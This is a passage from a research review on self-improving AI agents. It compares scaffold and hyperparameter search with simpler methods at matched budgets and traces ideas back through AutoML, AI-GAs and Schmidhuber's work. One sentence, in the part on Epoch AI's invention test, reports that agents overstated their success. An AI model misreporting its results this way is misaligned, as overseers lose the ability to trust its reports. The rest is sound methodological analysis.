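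The test therefore gives no sign that the discovered agent was a better improver than the agent that produced it, but it does not rule this out. Weco treats grade differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the usual variation between runs, and the gap here was 0.002. All the averages were also close to the main run's final grade of 0.778. If these tasks leave little room for higher grades, the test would be unlikely to detect a better improver.

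The test also compared AIDE₄₇ with a strong human-built agent instead of its own ancestor, AIDE₀. Luo and colleagues' R1 concerns whether an improver is better than it was before it changed, which here means comparing AIDE₄₇ with AIDE₀. AIDE₄₇ might well win that comparison even if it only equals the human-built agent. But for the loop to speed up when Weco promotes a discovered agent to improver, that agent has to beat the one it replaces.

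Better research scores may not carry over to the outer loop. The search selected agents that worked well with Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, while the outer loop in the main run used the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. AIDE₈₅'s design also helped stronger models on ALE-Bench, but it made no clear difference with Claude Fable 5 on MLE-Bench, perhaps because strong models benefit less from their scaffold.

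### What a decisive test would need

The most basic need is more runs. If AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent were equally good improvers, all three AIDE₄₇ runs would beat all three runs of the human-built agent by luck one time in 20. If final grades typically vary by 0.01 between runs, researchers would need about 63 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.005. At the pace of the original run, that would take about 500 days of running time in total, though many runs could happen at once.

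Weco itself notes that the final agents from those runs would also need testing on new tasks. Lu explains that a successor's better score isn't enough to show improvement when earlier results influenced which successor to test. Lu proposes comparing the old and new versions on the same fresh tasks and limiting the chance of a false result over the whole series of comparisons. Researchers also have to allow for differences between the tests and real use.

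Both improvers should have the same model, the same starting agent and the same total budget, including what they use for their own work. The starting agent should already produce answers in a readable format, to avoid the problem with Hyperagents' math grading. It should also score far enough below the maximum that a better improver can achieve a larger gain.

This would show at most that one round of rewriting had produced a better improver. For R2, AIDE₄₇ would have to rewrite itself into a successor. A control version without AIDE₄₇'s experience would use the same budget to produce another successor. Researchers would then have AIDE₄₇ and both successors improve the same new agent. If AIDE₄₇'s successor did better than both AIDE₄₇ and the control's successor, the first improvement would have contributed to the second.

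## Whether the search beats simpler methods at equal cost

Searching for a better agent takes a lot of computation, and a simpler method might have used it just as well. Weco gave every version of its research agent the same budget per task, but most of the studies in the last few sections compared the finished agent mainly with the original. A higher score may mean that the search found a better design, but it may also come from luck or from trying the same tasks many times.

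Researchers can separate these explanations with two tests. A *matched-budget comparison* gives every method the same feedback and the same amount of computation. A *held-out test* scores the result on tasks not used in the search.

### How luck and extra attempts can look like improvement

With agents, as with AutoML pipelines, the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than the winner's true performance. Suppose an agent solves any given task half the time, and a search tries ten edits to its scaffold that have no effect on this success rate, scoring each version on 20 tasks. The best of the ten scores will average about 67%, but the winning version will still average 50% in a held-out test.

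Extra attempts can also make a search look better than it is. If five of these versions each try every task, about 97% of the tasks (1 − 0.5⁵) will be solved by at least one version. But five attempts by the original agent would solve just as many, which researchers can only find out by giving it the same five attempts.

Researchers can measure a budget in attempts, tokens, processor time or elapsed time. A method can win by one measure and lose by another, so the result of a comparison can depend on what the study counts and what it leaves out.

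### Random search and network design

Researchers in network design debated this question first. Pham and colleagues had compared ENAS with a single random pair of cells, and Liu, Simonyan and Yang had compared DARTS with the best of 24 random designs. Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search a fairer test in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. They used ASHA, a version of successive halving for many processors, to train each random design for between one and 300 epochs.

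On CIFAR-10, ASHA tried more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days, about as much computation as Li and Talwalkar used for their own rerun of DARTS. All the methods in the table searched similar spaces, and Li and Talwalkar trained the final networks from the last three methods ten times each.

| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Average test error | Lowest test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENAS, as published | 0.5 | – | 2.89% |
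| Random search with early stopping (ASHA) | 9 | 3.03% | 2.85% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% | 2.71% |
| DARTS, rerun | 10 | 2.78% | 2.62% |

Li and Talwalkar point out that ASHA's 2.85% is lower than ENAS's 2.89%. But 2.85% is the best of ten training runs that averaged 3.03%, with a typical spread of 0.13 points, and chance alone would put the best of ten such runs at about 2.83%. ENAS also needed much less computation to find its cells, so the budgets were not matched. Random search did worse than DARTS by a quarter of a percentage point at a matched budget, only about half the gap that Liu, Simonyan and Yang had reported with their weaker random search.

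The results for language modeling were similar. With two GPU-days each, ASHA reached a perplexity of 56.4 on Penn Treebank and the rerun of DARTS reached 55.9. The published result for ENAS was 56.3, but Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce it from the final ENAS design and code.

They then combined random search with shared weights, as in ENAS but without a controller. This did about as well as DARTS on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 55.5. These methods therefore seem to benefit mostly from sharing weights, and little from the controller in ENAS or the gradients in DARTS.

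A second run with different random numbers gave a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5, and test error over six runs on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%. Li and Talwalkar also used CIFAR-10 test error to choose among candidate cells, so their best figures for that dataset are probably a little too good.

Finally, they checked 12 papers on network design published at three leading conferences since 2018. Repeating a result exactly requires the code for the search, the code for training and testing the final network, a record of any tuning of that network, and the random seeds, which fix the sequence of random choices. None of the 12 papers supplied the seeds, and only six supplied the search code, so nobody could repeat any of their results exactly.

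A published result can be sound even if the search doesn't beat simpler methods at equal compute. The rerun of DARTS gave an average error of 2.78%, almost the same as the published 2.76%. But the rerun also showed how much can depend on chance. Of the four designs it produced, the one that was best after 100 epochs of training was worst after 600.

### An agent that edits training code

In Andrej Karpathy's program autoresearch, a language model agent edits the training code of a much smaller language model, trains the small model for five minutes, checks the result and tries another edit. The score is in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits needed to store each byte of new text using the small model's predictions, so lower is better.

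Much of this work is hyperparameter tuning, for which AutoML already had good methods. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues compared nine methods on this task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). Each had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and ran three times. Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as the learning rates and the number of layers. A program extracted these settings from the code, and people chose the range for each. One version of Karpathy's agent could instead rewrite the training code freely.

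The classical methods included random search, SMAC, TPE and CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud:

x = μ + σz, with z drawn from N(0, C)

Here μ is the center of the cloud, σ is its size, and C, the covariance matrix, is its shape. After testing some candidates, CMA-ES moves the center toward the better ones and reshapes the cloud so that steps like the successful ones become more likely. If the best candidates combine a higher learning rate with a larger batch, the cloud tilts in that direction, and later candidates tend to raise both together.

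The training code initially scored about 0.991 bits per byte. The table gives each method's best score, averaged over its three runs, with the typical spread between runs.

| Method | Language model | Can change | Best score | Spread | Trials that ran out of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
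| TPE | none | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Karpathy's agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | all training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Karpathy's agent | Qwen3.5-27B | all training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | none | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Karpathy's agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

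With the 14 settings, the classical methods won easily. Karpathy's agent did worse than random search because it hardly moved from where it started. Its average step between trials was about a tenth as long as that of CMA-ES. LLAMBO, which replaces the surrogate in Bayesian optimization with a language model, moved too far. In the version closest to its original design, 48% of trials ran out of memory, although the model had information on which earlier settings had failed.

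The agent did much better when it could edit code freely. Ferreira and colleagues write that even with Claude Opus 4.6 it "still falls short of TPE", but the difference is 0.0002, about a tenth of the uncertainty from having only three runs each, so the two are tied on this evidence. TPE also had some help from people, who had chosen sensible ranges for its settings, while the agent had to search a much larger space on its own.

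### Centaur: a tuner and a language model together

Ferreira and colleagues designed Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model. On 70% of trials, Centaur tests the candidate CMA-ES proposes. On the other 30%, it gives the language model that proposal, the center, size and shape of CMA-ES's search distribution, the five best candidates and the last 20 trials. The language model nearly always replaces the proposal with its own. CMA-ES updates its distribution using every trial, including those the language model proposed.

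In one trial, for example, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 and attention over a long span of earlier text at every layer. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory. The trial got the best score of that run so far. CMA-ES has no built-in information about hardware, and it would need many trials to detect these effects.

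It is less clear that the language model's proposals were generally better. In the same run, they made up 32% of the trials but only 25% of those that set a new best score, so CMA-ES's proposals were at least as likely to bring an improvement. The model may help mainly by moving CMA-ES out of poor regions. That would fit the smaller spread between Centaur's runs, but testing it would require a control that makes random changes on 30% of trials.

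Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the proposals, the score was 0.9902, barely better than the starting code. When a model with only 0.8 billion parameters made 10% of them, the score was 0.9744, nearly as good as with Claude Opus 4.6 at 30%. Some of Claude Opus 4.6's apparent advantage may therefore come from poorly chosen percentages for the other models. However, each of these tests had only two runs, and choosing the best percentage after seeing the results also favors lucky scores.

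All these results come from one small training task. The 24-hour budget also leaves out the time the language models took to produce their proposals. TPE and CMA-ES take almost no time to produce theirs, so counting that time would favor them more.

### Newer models on a similar task

Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may be better tuners. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the company Prime Intellect, reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked on a related task, training a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. The starting code took 3,290 steps, and the best human result took 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of that gap. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 3,018, closing 39%.

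To rule out lucky scores, the test required an agent claiming a record to train its version eight times with random seeds it could not choose. The average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would reach about once in a thousand tries. In 62 of about 100 runs, the better agents measured how much results varied instead of using the figure in their instructions, which was slightly too high. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each did harm alone but helped together.

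Prime Intellect did not include a classical tuner, so the experiment doesn't show whether Fable 5 would beat TPE or Centaur with the same budget. Each model's result is also the best of several runs, since the company usually started at least three and continued the most promising one after 24 hours.

### Scaffold search and repeated attempts

TPE and CMA-ES can tune the numeric settings of a training program, but a scaffold is mostly text and code. The obvious simple alternative to searching for a better scaffold is to let the unchanged agent try again. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with AHE, Lin and colleagues' scaffold search, on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench. They gave each of four methods five attempts at each of the 89 tasks.

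- *Repeated sampling* makes five separate attempts with the original scaffold.
- *Sequential refinement* also keeps the original scaffold, but shows the agent a summary of its previous attempt.
- *Shared scaffold search* runs AHE, which revises one scaffold for all the tasks after each round.
- *Per-task scaffold search* revises the scaffold separately for each task.

The methods ran under two conditions. Without tests, the agent had to choose among its own answers or submit the last one. With tests, it learned after each attempt whether the answer was correct, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

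| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Shared scaffold search | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Per-task scaffold search | 71.8 | 85.6 |

When tests were available, AHE raised the score from 67.6% to 79.0%, but repeated sampling reached 82.0%. Counting single attempts, the agents with revised scaffolds solved 69.7%, so most of AHE's gain came from having five tries.

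The three-point difference between AHE and repeated sampling is less convincing. Most of it comes from GPT-5.4 mini, and AHE was slightly ahead with GPT-5.4. The safer conclusion is that AHE was no better than repeated sampling, rather than worse. AHE also used more computation than the table shows, because the budget includes attempts at the tasks but not the model calls used to read the records and rewrite the scaffold. However, Lin and colleagues ran AHE for ten rounds, and the five in this comparison may not have been enough.

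Wang and colleagues then had AHE search on 45 tasks and choose the best scaffold using ten more, and tested that scaffold on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. The score rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. With so few tasks, and only two runs of each experiment, the test could have missed a real gain of a few points. But it doesn't support the idea that AHE had found a generally better scaffold.

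### How different the held-out tasks are

Xu and colleagues used games to test agents on held-out tasks that differed from the search tasks to varying degrees. They ran ACE, AHE and a hyperagent system separately on each of six games, giving 18 combinations of method and game. They then tested the improved agents on new instances of the same game, on harder instances, and on another game that needs the same main ability.

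| Held-out tasks | Combinations that improved (of 18) |
| --- | --- |
| New instances, same difficulty | 16 |
| New instances, harder | 14 |
| Another game needing the same ability | 9 |

AHE improved on new instances in five of the six games, although it had gained nothing on new tasks in Terminal-Bench. These findings are compatible because new instances of a game follow the same rules as the old ones, while one terminal task may have little in common with the next. So a claim that an agent's improvements "generalize" means little without a description of the new tasks. Transfer could also depend on direction. All three methods did better at the puzzle game Sweepmine after improving on the game Hero, but slightly worse at Hero after improving on Sweepmine.

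### Where changing the scaffold did help

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench left little room for a scaffold search to improve the agent. A command line and a short prompt are enough for most of its tasks, and many of the remaining failures may come from the model. They therefore tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score reflects how much of a game the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

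The method here differs from AHE. The agent could rewrite parts of its scaffold at any time during a game, and each game had its own scaffold. Each scaffold started as VISTA, an existing scaffold built for such games, and the agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game. The table gives average scores on 25 games.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed scaffold, memory switched off | 43.3 | 21.1 |
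| Agent can change its memory (the original VISTA) | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can also change its skills, tools and other code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The last version beat the fixed scaffold by about 80% with both models. The agents wrote their own exploration tools, including one called frame_diff, and GPT-5.6 Terra's score in one game rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100. But the fixed scaffold was a weakened version of VISTA, and the gains over the original were 31% and 47%. Those gains are still large, and they show the benefit of letting an agent write tools and skills as well as notes.

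The budget of 2,000 actions covers only actions in the game, so an agent could think for longer or run its own tools without using any of it. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra computation. There was no held-out test, because the aim was to do well on each game, not to find a scaffold for other games. A better model may make much of this unnecessary, since VISTA's self-reported scores with Claude Opus 5 are perfect on all 25 games.

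A second experiment set a stricter limit of 12 hours of wall-clock time, including time spent changing the scaffold. In five strategy and adventure games, agents that could change their scaffolds scored 13% higher with Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% higher with GPT-5.4. They started from Claude Code and Codex, scaffolds that the models' own developers had carefully built. These gains are smaller than in ARC-AGI-3 but harder to attribute to extra time or a weak starting scaffold.

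### A short note against costly searches

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tested self-improving agents under the conditions an assistant faces in daily use, where tasks arrive one after another and the agent can learn only from those it has finished. They scored every task before the agent could learn from it and counted every token, including those used on improvements the agent tried and rejected. They call the tokens used for improvement the "RSI tax", after recursive self-improvement.

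The simple method keeps one running note of at most 2,048 tokens, roughly three pages. After every four tasks, the model reads the current note and excerpts from recent failed attempts. It then writes a new version, which goes into the prompt for later tasks without any check that it is better than the old one.

Zhang and colleagues compared this note with ReasoningBank, EvoSkill, Meta-Harness, RRSI and an agent that learned nothing. The tasks were 105 changes to software projects and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. They ran every task with both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and the table gives the combined results for the two models.

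| Method | Tasks solved (of 388) | Tokens used (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 207 | 0.93 |
| ReasoningBank | 203 | 1.00 |
| RRSI | 209 | 2.73 |
| EvoSkill | 210 | 3.04 |
| Meta-Harness | 217 | 2.55 |
| Running note | 225 | 0.95 |

The agent with the note solved the most tasks. Averaged over the four combinations of model and task set, it used 65.6% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill. These savings are far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in accuracy may well be, because the agent solved only eight more tasks than Meta-Harness did, and Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment once, with the tasks in one order.

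Testing candidates on earlier tasks took most of the improvement tokens, with 75% for Meta-Harness, 78% for EvoSkill and 94% for RRSI. In one case, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions of the agent it already had, compared with 182 million for all 89 new tasks. About half of the tokens Meta-Harness used for improvement went into scaffolds that the agent never used on a later task.

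The experiment put these methods at a disadvantage. Their developers had designed them to search once on a fixed set of tasks and then keep the result, but Zhang and colleagues had Meta-Harness and EvoSkill update after every four tasks and test candidates on only two or four recent ones. With four test tasks, one lucky success raises the score by 25 points, so the agent used a lot of resources to get very unreliable information. This version of EvoSkill also lacked the original's access to the correct answers.

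The running note in *The RSI Tax* is a form of self-improvement, although the paper's title could suggest that self-improvement isn't worth the resources it takes. The note is part of the agent's memory, so it changes the scaffold. It comes from the agent's own attempts and carries over from one task to the next, and the agent solved 18 more tasks with it than without any learning. The paper therefore compares a form of self-improvement that uses few resources with several that use many. None of these forms is recursive by the definition used here. For example, the instructions for rewriting the note never change.

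Skipping the tests cannot fully explain why the note did well, because ReasoningBank also stores lessons without testing them, and it solved slightly fewer tasks than the agent that learned nothing. The note may have done better because its writer knew from the official tests which attempts had failed, while ReasoningBank relied on a language model's judgment.

### Spreading the cost over later tasks

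Defenders of search can reply that a search is run only once, so enough later use can make up for the tokens it takes, as with a tool that a strong model writes for a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues accept that frequent reuse may justify a larger investment, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how much reuse is needed. On Terminal-Bench with DeepSeek, the agent with Meta-Harness used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note, but after 89 tasks its total was still 548 million tokens higher because of the search. If the search had stopped there and the saving had continued, the totals would have been equal after about 1,600 more tasks. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day would reach that point quickly. With GPT-6 Luna on the software projects, however, Meta-Harness used more tokens per task than the note, so no amount of reuse would have made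 up for the search.

The argument also applies to repeated sampling, which needs several attempts at every new task. A scaffold that solved as many tasks in one attempt as the original solves in five would save four attempts on each task.

But the saving depends on the improvement carrying over to later tasks. In Wang and colleagues' held-out test, AHE brought no gain on average, so further use would not have made up for the resources spent on its search. The scaffold that RRSI found for legal work did carry over to other professional tasks, but it used 50% more tokens per attempt than the original. Those extra tokens add up with every attempt, and only better results can make up for them.

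### Tuning a method and inventing one

The argument that a search's compute can be spread over many later uses is strongest for training algorithms. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI4AI-Bench* that researchers have to discover a better training algorithm only once, and every later training run benefits, including the run that produces the next agent. Tuning usually has to be repeated for each new model or dataset.

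Chi and colleagues built a benchmark to find out whether agents can improve training algorithms or only tune them. Its ten research projects range from fine-tuning a coding model to removing unneeded weights from a large network. An agent gets four hours and one GPU to rewrite a project's code, with a quick test to guide it. The benchmark then runs the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the result by a measure the agent could not use. It runs the original code the same way and sets that result at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible value.

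Across 290 attempts by six combinations of model and scaffold, the average score was 0.166. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code, averaged 0.250. In 124 of the attempts, the agent made the project worse or produced no working model.

A language model sorted 263 of the submissions by what they changed. In 141, the agents changed only how the training run went, such as its length, its hyperparameters or which saved version of the model to keep, and the average score was 0.126. In the other 122, they also changed how the model learned, such as its loss, update rule or data, and the average score was 0.226. Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that changes to how the model learned caused the better scores, because stronger agents made such changes more often. Agents set to reason for longer also made them more often, with the share rising from 8% at the lowest setting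 to 64% at the highest.

Agents can improve how a model learns without inventing a new method. In one project, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 17% of its puzzles. Several agents instead generated many puzzles, labeled each step with the best move and trained the model to copy those moves, after which it solved them all. Researchers have used this technique, called imitation learning, for decades. Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and the winning changes all resembled published ones.

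To test directly whether an agent can invent a method, researchers need one that works but that the agent cannot have read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. It uses Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced it and had to find a new technique that would bring an equally large improvement. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The agents also overstated their success.

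This is early evidence from a single technique. The comparison is also tougher on the agents than it may appear, because researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same starting code, time and computing budget as the agents, and include their failed attempts.

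## How the ideas traveled: people, software and credit

MIPRO tunes prompts with Optuna, the same library that developers use to tune learning rates. This is the easiest route from AutoML to agents to check, because Optuna appears in the code. Ideas now also travel in the other direction through Optuna. Ferreira and colleagues used it to run TPE and CMA-ES in their comparison with language model agents. They also tested a version of LLAMBO, a tuner built on a language model, from OptunaHub, Optuna's collection of add-ons.

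For most other links the evidence consists of citations, careers and dates.

### An agent framework that began in an AutoML library

AutoGen, a popular framework for building teams of language model agents, started inside FLAML, an open-source library for AutoML and tuning. According to AG2's *What's New in AutoGen?* (2024), the team first published two smaller studies, EcoOptiGen and MathChat, and then a report on the agent framework in August 2023. Chi Wang (2024), one of AutoGen's developers, told a Microsoft research forum that the team moved it to its own repository in October 2023.

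EcoOptiGen connects the two fields most directly. AutoGen's documentation lists it as a 2023 AutoML conference paper, under the full title *Cost-Effective Hyperparameter Optimization for Large Language Model Generation Inference*. EcoOptiGen searches over settings such as how many answers to request from a model and how much randomness to allow. It leaves the model's weights fixed, so the team was already using AutoML methods to tune the settings around a language model.

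The shared repository is weaker evidence that the rest of AutoGen came from AutoML. Developers program how its agents talk to each other, and that isn't an AutoML idea just because the code was once in FLAML. A later feature, AgentOptimizer, is closer to AutoML because it revised the set of Python functions that agents use, based on how well the agents solved training tasks. Hu and colleagues list it among the earlier attempts at what they call automated design of agentic systems. AG2 has since removed AgentOptimizer.

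### Researchers who worked on both sides

Frank Hutter co-developed SMAC (2011), Auto-WEKA (2013) and auto-sklearn (2015). He also helped organize the AutoML workshops from 2014 to 2021, and in 2022 he co-founded the AutoML conference, which published EcoOptiGen in its second year. In 2026 he helped test SMAC and other tuners against language model agents. Hutter had a stake in the result as a co-developer of SMAC, but TPE, which other researchers had developed, performed slightly better than SMAC.

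Shengran Hu, first author of the ADAS paper, had worked on network design before turning to agents. The paper cites his *Accelerating Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search by Random-Weight Evaluation* (2021) twice, once as an example of automated network design and once for optimizing several goals together, such as performance and cost. Hu therefore knew the three-part scheme from his own research when he and his colleagues adopted it from network design.

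Jeff Clune, the senior author of the ADAS paper, came from evolutionary computation. His profile at CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that funds his chair, lists neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks, among his fields. His CV lists a 2008 article on whether a search can tune itself, a question that also arises with self-improving agents. The article found that natural selection sets mutation rates poorly for the long term when the path to a better solution leads through worse ones. Population-based training has a similar weakness, because it favors settings that help quickly.

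According to his own page, Clune was a founding member of Uber's AI lab and later worked at OpenAI before becoming a professor at the University of British Columbia. Vorwerck (2019), in *Advancing AI*, reports that Clune's team at Uber won a best paper award at GECCO, an evolutionary computation conference, for the POET algorithm, which generates its own challenges and learns to solve them.

### AI-generating algorithms

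Much of the reasoning behind ADAS comes from Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019). An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, learns by itself how to produce general AI. Clune contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers discover the parts of an intelligent machine one by one and someone eventually combines them. He lists several dozen candidate parts, including options, self-play and good learning rates, and doubts that researchers could easily find them all. Combining them would be even harder, because a part that works well with some others may fail with the rest.

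Clune gave two reasons to think an algorithm could do better. The first was that learning had gradually replaced hand design in computer vision. Researchers first wrote vision programs by hand, then designed features by hand and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let it learn the features too. Clune expected the same shift in the design of learning systems, and pointed to architecture search, which had set records on the image benchmarks CIFAR and ImageNet. The second reason was that Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, had already produced human intelligence.

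An AI-GA would need to search for architectures, search for learning algorithms, and generate environments to learn in. Clune calls these the three pillars. The first two largely overlap with AutoML and meta-learning, and he considered the third the hardest and least studied.

Both reasons are weaker than they sound. Random search later did nearly as well as the sophisticated methods in the search spaces that had produced many record-setting architectures, so the people who designed those spaces deserved more of the credit than the records suggested. Evolution shows that the approach can work, but Clune acknowledged that it took "unfathomable amounts of computation." He thought, with high uncertainty, that an AI-GA was more likely than the manual approach to reach general AI first.

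Hu and colleagues apply the same argument to agents. They cite Clune for the claim that learned solutions replace hand-designed ones, and use the same example from computer vision. They too argue that it would take very long to find and combine all the parts by hand, which for agents include step-by-step reasoning, memory and tool use. They place ADAS within the first two pillars. They therefore took their reason for automating agent design from the AI-GA paper and their way of describing the task from AutoML.

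The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the same group, also drew on reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues write that a 2019 paper on Go-Explore, which Clune co-wrote, inspired their rule for choosing which agent to build on. Go-Explore is a method for games with very rare rewards. It keeps an archive of situations the player has reached and returns to promising ones to explore further. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead.

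Clune has since taken the idea into business. His startup, Recursive Superintelligence, raised more than $650 million within a few months, according to Schlak (2026) in the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* Clune told the magazine that he saw a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five.

### Genetic programming and EURISKO as rival ancestors

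Ren and colleagues hardly mention AutoML in their survey's account of this history. Their account runs from early theories of self-reproducing machines through Lenat's programs to Schmidhuber's thesis and the Gödel machine, with one sentence on neural architecture search. They compare self-improving agents with reinforcement learning, online learning and active learning, but not with AutoML.

This account is most convincing for agents that rewrite their own code. Lenat's first well-known program, the Automated Mathematician, used rules of thumb to propose and extend mathematical concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, could also rewrite the rules, because it stored them as pieces of code. AutoML tools rarely change themselves in this way. Auto-sklearn, for example, changes pipelines but not its own search. Genetic programming is closer to self-rewriting agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine also evolves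 programs, but it uses a language model to write the variations.

Zhang and colleagues credit Schmidhuber's thesis, the Gödel machine and Darwinian evolution, and their discussion of related work mentions neither AutoML nor genetic programming. But they cite work in which Joel Lehman and colleagues used a language model to produce the mutations in genetic programming, so the method reached them at least indirectly. EURISKO is connected to their work indirectly, through Schmidhuber's thesis. An online bibliography of genetic programming lists both "genetic programming" and "EURISKO" as keywords for the thesis, but this doesn't show that any particular mechanism from EURISKO was carried over.

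Defenders of the AutoML account can reply that genetic programming is also part of AutoML's history. TPOT evolved pipelines with it, and AutoML-Zero evolved complete learning algorithms. They can add that EURISKO relied on its user's judgment, whereas today's searches score every candidate automatically, as AutoML tools have done from the start. AutoML's influence on some agent methods is also documented, in MIPRO's code and in the definition of ADAS.

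Both accounts may also give earlier systems too much credit. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where useful changes are extremely rare. A language model can propose sensible changes from the start, and it learned to do so from human text, not from EURISKO or Auto-WEKA.

On this evidence, AutoML is the better-documented source of prompt tuning and ADAS. The Darwin Gödel Machine draws more on evolutionary computation and Schmidhuber's work, and its selection rule comes from reinforcement learning.

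### Schmidhuber's claims to priority

In slides from 2017, Schmidhuber called his thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". He contrasted it with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 remarks on an intelligence explosion, which he called informal. A library record from the Technical University of Munich confirms that the thesis dates from 1987.

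Whether Schmidhuber's thesis was first depends on what counts as a concrete design. EURISKO was several years older and was a working program, while the thesis reported no experiment in which a program demonstrably improved its own way of learning. Schmidhuber answers that EURISKO relied on its user and so left the loop open, which is a real difference. His statement seems defensible if it is read literally, as a claim about a design for a closed loop, but it does not mean that he had built such a system by 1987.

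Zhang and colleagues, none of whom belongs to Schmidhuber's group, present the Darwin Gödel Machine as an attempt to realize what he had proposed. This is better evidence of his influence than anything in the survey he co-wrote. Hu and colleagues cite his thesis and the Gödel machine when they suggest that a future meta-agent could also improve itself. The technology site The Decoder, in *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*, presented the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a revival of his idea. That connection is beyond doubt, since Schmidhuber co-wrote the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper, as well as the one on GPTSwarm.

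The argument over Schmidhuber's priority has mostly been about his 1991 neural networks, which he considers forerunners of today's language models. In *Five Months in Munich*, the blogger akmaier agrees that several of these early results correspond closely to parts of modern systems, but asks readers in the subtitle not to erase "the decades that made it scale". The same distinction between early ideas and later scaling is useful for self-improvement. Schmidhuber described the goal and several possible mechanisms very early. The Darwin Gödel Machine adopted the goal but dropped proof as the mechanism, and it depends on language models and coding benchmarks that came decades later.

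These priority claims also provide little information about prompt tuning. Promptbreeder resembles the thesis in that it evolves its own way of changing prompts, but the idea could have been invented independently.

### New words for old ideas

Schmidhuber often changed the terms he used for his own work, depending partly on the audience. According to an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he presented his work on self-modifying policies and the Gödel machine as meta-learning at two workshops on that subject, although three years earlier he had called it recursive self-improvement.

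| Year | Term | Where he used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1987 | Learning how to learn | Title of his thesis |
| 1994 | Incremental self-improvement | *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* |
| 2017 | Recursive self-improvement | Conference slides |
| 2020 | Metalearning | Schmidhuber's history of his own work |
| 2026 | Self-improvement in agentic systems | Survey with Ren and colleagues |

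AutoGen's developers changed their terms even faster. In 2023 they called the search for good settings for a fixed model "hyperparameter optimization". By March 2024 they described AgentOptimizer, which searched for good functions for a fixed model, as a way of training agents. AutoML researchers talk about configurations and pipelines, while agent researchers talk about scaffolds and harnesses. In 2026 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement. A paper Clune co-wrote on meta-learning designs for an agent's memory won one of the workshop's prizes.

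The new words are partly justified, because a scaffold can contain tools that act on the outside world and code that controls what happens next, which "configuration" doesn't usually cover. But anyone who searches the literature for "harness" or "self-improvement" will miss most of what AutoML researchers learned about overfitting to validation data and how well random search can do.

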